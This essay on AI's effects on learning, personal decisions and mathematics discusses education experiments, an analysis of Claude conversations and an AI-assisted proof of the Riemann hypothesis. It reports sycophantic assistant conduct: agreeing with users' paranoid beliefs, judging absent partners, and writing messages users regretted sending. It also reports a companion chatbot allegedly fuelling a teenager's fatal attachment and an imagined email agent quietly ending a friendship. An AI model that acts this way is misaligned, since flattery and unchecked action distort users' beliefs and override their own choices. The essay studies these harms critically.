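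Surrender can therefore be sensible for each person. Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot 100 questions a month, it gets 99 right, and each answer takes five minutes to check. She would spend more than eight hours finding one mistake. If that mistake would only have led to an awkward email, she is right not to check, and she meets Raz's first condition for following a better judge. But a million people who reason as she does provide almost no oversight of the system they share. When one of them does object, a manager who knows the statistics has good reason to trust the chatbot's answer over theirs.

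The obvious remedy is to check only the answers that would have serious consequences if wrong. A nurse can look up a drug dose but accept a chatbot's meeting summary without checking it. This works as long as people can tell which answers matter and still know enough to check them. Whether they know enough depends on what they learn while the chatbot is helping.

### School mathematics in Turkey

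The best-known experiment on learning took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues assigned about fifty classes, with nearly a thousand students, to one of three ways of practising mathematics (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). Some classes had only their textbooks and notes, others had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and the rest had a tutoring version of that chatbot. Teachers had supplied the tutoring version with the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints but not the answer.

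In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam with no books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised, and both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

During practice, students with textbooks scored 28 out of 100 on average. The ordinary chatbot raised this by 48 percent and the tutoring chatbot by 127 percent. In the exam, students who had practised with textbooks scored 32, and those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored about 5 points, or 17 percent, lower. Students who had used the tutoring chatbot did about as well as those who had used textbooks.

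Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. The most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time when asked for an answer, but the researchers found no clear sign that its errors of reasoning on a practice problem made students do worse on the matching exam problem. If students did use it as a crutch, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't help, and it would remove one of the few reasons they have to work through the answer.

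The students with the ordinary chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutoring chatbot wrongly believed they had done better in the exam than they would have without it. This matters for agency because someone who doesn't know they are losing a skill by using a tool can't decide whether the tool is worth the loss.

The tutoring chatbot did prevent the harm, but students who more than doubled their practice scores with it learned no more than students with a textbook. Other experiments have found learning gains. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent for those with no help. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that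 found large learning gains from AI overall, but smaller or negative effects on higher-order skills.

### Ten minutes with an assistant

The harm can appear very quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked on twelve fraction problems, and some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People who had started with GPT-5 solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone throughout, and they skipped nearly twice as many.

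That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had dropped people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and AI had helped some weak solvers pass this test. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand. The gap narrowed to 71 percent against 77, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 76 percent against 89, and people who had lost the AI did skip more.

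In the second experiment, 61 percent of people with the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65 percent of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as the 77 percent solved by the control group, which never had an AI. These results don't establish that asking for hints is safe, because people chose how to use the AI. The few who ignored it completely solved 89 percent. Ignoring the AI is very unlikely to have taught them fractions, so they were probably more determined to begin with, even though their scores on the easy screening problems were similar. Some of the advantage of the people who asked for hints may have the same source.

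Participants may also have skipped questions because they felt cheated after losing a free helper, and they earned the same whether they were right or wrong. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they can't tell whether the effect would have lasted until the next morning. The experiments do show that people benefited less from practice with an AI available than from practice without one.

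### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. All 52 then took a quiz without the assistant.

People with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17 percent, though it is closer to 15 percent of the available points. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. It did help people finish, since four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second task.

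The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into and fixed more errors, which is presumably how they learned. Losing this skill matters because people need it to supervise code that an AI writes. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which published the result on its own website. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so commercial interest is unlikely to have exaggerated the harm.

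Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the people with the assistant by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
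| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them, so the percentages are only suggestive. The two people at the top let the assistant write their code, but unlike the people who delegated everything, they then asked how it worked. The people at the bottom were busy for half an hour and learned the least, so staying involved isn't enough if all someone does is pass error messages back and forth.

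How much this matters depends on the programmer. Not learning Trio is fine for someone who needs it once, for a script that sorts holiday photos, but it is a serious loss for a junior engineer who will be responsible for code like this for years. Yet people find it hard to avoid using AI even when told to. In an early trial run, 35 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

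### Brain recordings and longer studies

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a widely reported study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, seemed to find a deeper harm. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG). Activity in different parts of the brain was least coordinated in the people using ChatGPT. The researchers suggested that such users build up a "cognitive debt".

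Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticised the study's small sample, EEG analysis, inconsistent reporting and lack of transparency. The lower brain activity recorded in people who used ChatGPT also doesn't show that they became less able to write. A person who lets ChatGPT write an essay is doing less, so one would expect less activity. A final session could have shown a loss of ability, because people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written without it used it, but only 18 people came back. *PAUSE* (2026), a questionnaire for people who want to reflect on their use of AI, nonetheless cites the study in support of an item about finding it harder to hold a long argument in one's head.

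Better evidence on longer periods comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that millions of American students use. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million of its learning records from 2015 to 2025. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the time students spent on word problems fell steadily relative to graph problems. By the autumn of 2025 it had fallen by about 27 percent among college students, 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds.

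The time college students spent on word problems in placement tests fell when the tests were unsupervised, but did not fall at all when they were supervised. If students had simply become faster, the time should have fallen in both. It is hard to think of an explanation for the difference other than chatbots.

The evidence on learning is more limited and comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems, with a confidence interval from a 2 percent fall to a 44 percent fall. A 25 percent fall in the odds would lower a success rate of 60 percent to about 53 percent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent.

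Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could have raised performance on unsupervised tests while lowering it on supervised ones. This seems too strong. The rise shows that students use chatbots during unsupervised tests, but the fall could have a separate cause, such as weaker reading after the pandemic school closures, which would hurt performance on word problems more than on graphs. The researchers never observed anyone using AI and could not follow individual students from practice to test. Four of the five work for the company that owns ALEKS. Even so, the result matches that of the Turkish experiment, which used random assignment, and the two together make it more likely that AI has a lasting effect on students than either would alone.

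### Whether chatbots are like calculators

Pupils have used calculators for half a century, and the research on their effects is fairly reassuring. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back.

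Rismanchian and colleagues argue that chatbots differ from calculators because a calculator leaves the student to work out what to calculate. They add that calculators caused no decline in what students retained, but neither their study nor the other experiments include data on calculators. Liu and colleagues gave people problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, which many calculators can solve, but had no group that used a calculator. Such a group might have done just as badly once the calculator was taken away, so these results can't show that a chatbot is worse than a calculator for problems that a calculator can solve.

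A better explanation is that a tool harms learning when it does the step the learner is there to practise. This fits the results for the fourth-graders, who were still learning arithmetic, and for the older pupils, who were learning to set up equations and lost little by leaving the sums to a machine. It also fits the Turkish students, who did worse after using a chatbot that gave answers but not after using one that gave hints. On this account, a chatbot used only for arithmetic would do an older student no more harm than a calculator does. But pupils eventually outgrow the harm a calculator can do, because their lessons move on to things it can't help with, whereas a chatbot can also do the later steps, such as setting up the equation, writing the proof or finding the bug.

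## Handing personal decisions to an AI assistant

Nobody can grade a woman's decision to stop speaking to her sister the way a teacher grades an equation, because the right choice depends partly on what she values and the consequences may take years to appear. Researchers who study AI advice on personal matters therefore do more than count errors. They look for signs that people understand their situation less accurately, or act less like themselves, after talking to an AI.

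### Rating conversations for disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

They looked for situational disempowerment, which they define as having false beliefs, making value judgments that are not one's own, or acting against one's values. An AI could lead the woman with the sister into any of these. It could falsely convince her that her sister spread a rumour, talk her into caring more about winning than about her family, or write a cold message that she sends but doesn't mean. The definition ignores how many options a person has, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values counts as empowered.

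Transcripts seldom show what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this with visiting a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health. Every consultation has some potential to disempower the patient, but the patient is disempowered only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their interests. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or coming back to complain about having followed the AI's advice.

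Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For value judgments, occasionally asking for the AI's opinion counts as mild, regularly asking it to settle questions such as whether one is a good person counts as moderate, and trusting only the AI's ethical guidance counts as severe. Opus also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

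Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. That is weaker agreement than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The first model also lost just over a tenth of the conversations the researchers wanted to keep.

### What the conversations contained

About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Severe potential for the other two distortions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

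These rates are low, but chatbots have a great many users. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

The service would have 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. These figures assume that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar people, which nobody has established. They also count conversations, not people, and one person could account for dozens of them during a very bad week.

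The researchers detected actual distortion of reality in 0.048 percent of conversations and actual distortion of action in 0.018 percent, or 48,000 and 18,000 conversations a day on the same assumption. They detected no actual distortion of value judgments. They also looked for actual distortion in conversations rated moderate, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that ended in harm.

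Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, since few people who regret a message go back to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but classifier errors matter a lot at such low rates. If the classifiers wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent.

The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the distortions, compared with about 5 percent for health and wellness and under 1 percent for software development. Software made up about 40 percent of all use, so a large part of Claude's use carries little of this risk.

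The AI agreed with what users already believed, or gave a precise answer to something nobody could know, more often than it invented facts, which was rare. The most common subject was what other people think and feel. After hearing only a user's account of a partner's behaviour, for example, the AI would declare the partner a narcissist. In the worst cases, users offered technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was watching them, and the AI agreed. It also wrote romantic messages word for word and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them. In about 50 instances, people had sent partners, relatives or exes messages that the AI wrote or coached, and many regretted it at once, typically with comments such as "It wasn't me."

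In nearly all the conversations that could have distorted users' value judgments, the users had asked for the AI's verdict. Asking for help doesn't always reduce a person's agency. Someone who freezes on the phone may stick to her values better if she has a script for telling her father that she won't lend him money again. Unless she reports back, her transcript can look much like one from someone who no longer wants to think for herself.

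### Why user approval is a poor guide

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues tracked changes in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025.

The cause is unclear. People talked more about high-risk subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, although the increase took months. People may also have grown more willing to confide in an AI. Or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may have rated failed code, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

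Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. They also rated conversations above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values. The low ratings make sense because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret. A user who still believes that her colleagues are plotting against her has no reason to be dissatisfied with the AI that confirmed it.

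Developers commonly build a preference model, which learns to predict which responses people like, and then train the assistant to produce responses that this model scores highly. If people like being told that they are right, the assistant may learn to tell them so. In experiments that Sharma and colleagues cite, talking to a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else.

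The researchers also tested a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and checked which answers the preference model scored highest. Selecting those answers did not make disempowering replies much more or less common, whereas selecting by raw user ratings might have made them more common. A company that wants fewer such replies would probably have to deliberately reward replies that avoid disempowering users. For instance, it could ask people a month later whether they were glad they had sent the message.

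### Whether people follow the advice and benefit from it

Transcripts rarely show what people do after a chat ends. To find out, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. In the trial, 2,302 people in Britain talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95 percent answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

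Among participants who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. Giving the chatbot personal details about the participant raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. The increase is small, but an assistant that stores a year of conversations has far more information about its user than a questionnaire provides.

Participants followed the chatbot's high-stakes advice more than 60 percent of the time, with no clear difference from low-stakes advice. The researchers suggest that people fail to adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. But it isn't obvious that participants should have relied on the chatbot less, because following its advice on serious matters was reasonable if nearly all of it was sound. Only 0.09 percent of its messages were potentially harmful, and a filter stopped those before anyone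 saw them.

The trial could not ethically test the more important question of whether people would have followed bad advice just as readily. The experiments on cognitive surrender suggest that many would. But *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalised assistants, cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI gave poor reasons for it.

The advice did not make people happier than a chat about hobbies did. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

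No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Three weeks is also too short to judge a change of career, and well-being is only one measure of good advice. A man who has a mole examined has benefited even if his mood is the same. The figures on following advice are self-reported, and the hobby group's 59.5 percent suggests that many people counted fairly minor things as following it. Still, the trial offers little evidence that people follow AI advice because it has made their lives better.

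### How common advice and companionship are

Asking an AI for personal advice is already common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. These percentages are medians across the countries, and "advice" meant help with a worry or a decision (Pplware, *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*). Gallup interviewed 15,925 people between May and August 2026. It did not select them at random in 14 of the countries (Infobae, *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots*, 2026), so the figures may not hold for young people in general.

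After Gallup adjusted for other factors, people who used AI as a companion had about 70 percent higher odds of being very lonely than those who didn't. If 25 percent of the others were very lonely, for example, about 36 percent of the companion users would be. The survey can't show whether loneliness leads people to chatbots or chatbots make them lonelier. Of the respondents, 93 percent had a close friend they saw in person.

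Another survey asked 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland whom they found it easy to talk to about personal matters. The Express Tribune's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support survey shows* reports that 68 percent named friends, 61 percent parents, 51 percent chatbots and 37 percent psychologists. These figures don't show whether chatbots more often replace talks with good friends, which is a loss, or are used by people who would otherwise talk to no one, which may be a gain.

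The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. In its survey of these users, more than a third complained that their chatbot agreed with them too much, but they kept using it, and many said it gave them comfort and good advice.

### Agents that act for their users

When a chatbot drafts a message, the user can still reconsider before sending it. An AI agent, which carries out tasks itself, can remove that chance. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases by how the interaction between people and AI had failed, and found 54 cases of unhealthy dependency.

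In 49 of these cases, the user took part in each exchange, and most of the dependency came from confiding in the AI or consulting it. One case concerns a 14-year-old boy who became intensely attached to a companion chatbot over ten months, withdrew from his family and friends, and died by suicide. A lawsuit alleges that the chatbot fuelled his attachment. An AI that can only converse can evidently still create a dangerous dependency.

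In the other five cases, the system acted largely on its own, and people came to depend on it because it worked. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his final trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings. Each uneventful journey had given him another reason to think he didn't need to watch. Bainbridge's plant operators also had difficulty staying attentive, but they were trained for the job.

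The same thing could happen with an agent that answers someone's email. She reads every reply in the first week, skims them in the second, and has stopped looking by the summer. In October the agent politely tells an old friend that she is too busy to meet. The friend doesn't write again, and nothing in her inbox looks like an error.

Five incidents are very few, and a driving system is an imperfect model for an email assistant. The databases also contain only publicly reported incidents. News outlets cover crashes but not friendships that an agent allowed to lapse, so the counts can't show how common such dependency is.

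Wang and colleagues argue that users need controls between handing over everything and doing everything themselves. An obvious one is to require approval before each action, but people who have approved many good actions soon stop reading the requests. Typing "don't contact my family" into the chat is also weak, because other instructions can outweigh it. Blocking the agent's access to certain contacts would be firmer, and would let the user decide once, while she is paying attention, which relationships she wants to handle herself.

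### Doctors, priests and friends

One objection is that people have always handed personal decisions to others. Patients follow doctors, believers ask priests whether they may remarry, and teenagers let friends decide whether they should call a boy. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this objection. They do not count deference in itself as disempowerment, and they note that adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them.

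AI advice can also be better than the advice a person would otherwise get. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI answers with the most popular answers on Reddit and ranked the AI's higher for both effectiveness and warmth. A person with nobody sensible to ask may benefit a lot from AI advice.

The evidence on harm has no human baseline. Friends probably call someone's boyfriend a narcissist quite often after hearing one side of the story, but Sharma and colleagues did not measure how often. *Tailored to you* mentions a comparison in which AI advice was more sycophantic than advice from crowds of people, but strangers have little reason to flatter anyone, and close friends might do no better than the AI.

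Human advisers, however, offer protections that chatbots mostly lack. A doctor has ethical training and can lose her licence, and her patient can get a second opinion from someone who trained elsewhere. A believer who asks a priest about divorce knows roughly which values will shape the answer. A friend may remember that the last boyfriend had the same faults, and will have to spend time with the new one. She is also not always available, which gives the person time to think about the question alone. Sharma and colleagues want developers to reveal more about the values their models express, which would give users some idea of what shapes the advice. A company could also build an assistant that remembers past boyfriends, though the British trial suggests that people would then follow its advice slightly more often.

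No one yet knows whether the missing protections do lasting damage. Sharma and colleagues worry that small distortions compound. For example, a woman who breaks with her sister over a false rumour loses someone who might have corrected the next mistake, and she may then rely on the AI more. Their data can't test this because they cover only single conversations with one company's users, not what happened afterwards. A proper test would follow the same people for years and also interview those close to them, such as the sister.

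## AI proofs that are verified but not yet understood

In mathematics, unlike in personal advice, a computer can check every step of an argument. In November 2026 a mathematician and an AI found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the subject. Within a day other mathematicians knew it was correct, though none of them could explain why it worked.

The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, which nothing divides except 1 and the number itself. Primes get rarer higher up. They make up 25 percent of the numbers up to 100, but only about 7.8 percent of those up to a million. A smooth formula estimates how many there are up to any number x, and Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 implies that the true count never strays far from the estimate. (Its exact form places the zeros of a function called zeta on a single line, apart from some obvious ones.)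 In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis holds, then for every x from 2,657 upwards the estimate is wrong by less than

(√x · ln x) / 8π.

At a million, this limit on the error is about 550. The actual error is about 130, since the formula gives 78,628 primes and there are 78,498. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

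### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

After graduating in 2014, Levent Alpöge told a Turkish broadcaster that he dreamed of solving the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. In 2026, as an employee of Anthropic, he worked on it with the company's AI, Claude. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that they started in earnest on 6 October and made the decisive breakthrough on 15 November.

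Alpöge built on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement about a simpler system, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses functions with repeated zeros at the same point, which calculus can detect. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3, and its derivative, 2(x − 3), is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't work for them. Alpöge used a chain of mathematical transformations instead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, proposing √X transformations for a sum over the numbers up to X. A sum up to a million would need a thousand transformations in a row.

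In the note announcing the proof, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said he had found two promising ideas in a toy version of the problem and steered Claude to the real setting that most resembled it. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote, he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

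Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, and Claude supplied much of what made it work. This account comes from Alpöge himself, who works for the company that sells Claude. Nobody has tested whether Claude would have succeeded with a less gifted partner or on its own.

On 20 November, Alpöge published four pages of explanation and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Newspapers repeated the claim that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later called that number a joke, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. He also said the code was "full of garbage obviously". Colleagues at Anthropic soon cut it to about 300,000 lines, and a version posted on 25 November had 76,000. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, confirmed that version too with his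 own computer checks, which he described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

### What a proof assistant guarantees

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step of a formal proof. The check works as follows.

1. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. People used to do this slowly by hand, but AI can now write the code.
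2. Lean breaks the proof down into elementary inferences, each small enough for a fixed rule to cover.
3. A small program called the kernel tests every inference against those rules and rejects the proof if any of them fails.
4. Other kernels, in different programming languages, repeat the test, because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.
5. People read the statement of the theorem, its definitions and its axioms, to confirm that it says what they meant.

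Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel applies fixed rules, whereas Claude's methods are statistical. Having one computer check another's work is therefore not circular, though it may sound so. The kernel checks a step the same way whether Claude reasoned its way to it or guessed it.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof. One independent checker accepted it in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three minutes. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need about 200 days to read the proof. The communities that maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof the day after its release. Two of the checkers they used have been formally proved unable to accept an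 incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The fifth step still needs people, and it is easy to get wrong. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. Someone who declared a firm's income and costs as natural numbers could write a valid proof that income minus costs never falls below zero, even if the firm's costs exceeded its income.

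For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib before anyone had a proof to fit it to. Experts could read that statement and its definitions, even though nobody could read the proof's 17 million lines. Sutherland also found that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not assume the hypothesis itself.

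A mathematician who accepts the theorem is deferring on unusually good grounds, because she knows what the checkers tested and can run them herself.

Ordinary reading is less reliable than formal checking. Alessandro Masullo worked for almost 12 years, without AI, on a 940-page proof. It was still unfinished when it became public, on the same day as Alpöge's. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a press report in which Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, called the proof credible and without major gaps. Masullo himself said it was in no state to circulate. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their AI agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

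### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

A simple theorem shows the difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why. The sum of the first few odd numbers is always a square; for example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Algebra confirms this for any number of terms. A drawing shows why, because each new odd number adds an L-shaped border along two sides of a square of dots, making the next larger square. Someone who has seen the drawing can then ask what happens with cubes.

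In late November mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true but not why. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that no human yet understood the proof, as ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof did not answer the question "why?" at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Within a couple of weeks, Defector wrote that some leading mathematicians were starting to understand the proof.

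Mathematicians had met this problem before with the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced all possible maps to nearly 2,000 arrangements and had a computer check each one, which nobody could do by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians who accepted this proof were relying partly on an experiment. Proof assistants later verified the whole argument, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts. This removed the doubt about errors, but the long list of cases gave no more insight than before.

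Appel and Haken understood their own strategy and left only the cases to the computer. Some of the ideas in the Riemann proof came from Claude, so people understood less of it at first, but they may be able to recover more of what was missing. In fifty years nobody has found a proof of the four colour theorem that a person could check by hand, whereas the code for the Riemann proof shrank more than 200-fold in five days. Shorter code can be harder to read, though, if its author has removed everything that would help a reader.

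A result from earlier the same month shows that AI proofs can be understood. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about a large body of data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the conjecture on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that Lean had verified the proof and that experts had also gone through it and understood it. The Riemann proof was so hard to follow because it was long and disorganized and used a wide range of mathematics,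 and a machine's involvement does not by itself cause any of these problems.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

Some philosophers think a formal check is not enough. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must contain ideas that people can understand and pass on. They connect this requirement with independence. Mathematicians often trust one another's results, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone, and no one can do that by reading 17 million lines.

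This is a real loss, though a smaller one than the title suggests, because people who run the checker themselves don't have to take somebody's word for the result. People could understand Masullo's draft well enough to discuss it, but it did not prove the hypothesis. Alpöge's code proved it, which turned hundreds of conditional results into theorems. De Toffoli and Duede could reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people understand, but they would then need another word for something that settles a question beyond reasonable doubt without being understood.

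The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the result to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. The comparison is fair for people who value working out a proof, but the result is still useful to people who only need the answer.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had already proposed a way to value both. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides the work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and putting it into textbooks in its most natural form, which Tao calls canonicalization. For centuries progress at one stage usually brought progress at the others, so mathematicians could reward whoever was first and largely rely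 on the rest to follow. AI weakens that connection because it speeds up the early stages far more than the later ones. In one test of ten new research problems, AI systems solved seven to a referee's satisfaction, with computing costs of tens to hundreds of dollars each.

Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and textbooks. He also argued, in a talk covered by the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), that engineers and physicists need textbooks because they won't search the latest journals for theorems they could use.

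His rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge would have failed this test in November, and Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that he released a proof he did not fully understand. But releasing the code allowed other people to shorten it, map it and extend its method within ten days. Mathematicians could allow anyone to release a verified proof immediately and save most of the credit for whoever makes it understandable. A newer practice instead encourages the race to be first. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up.

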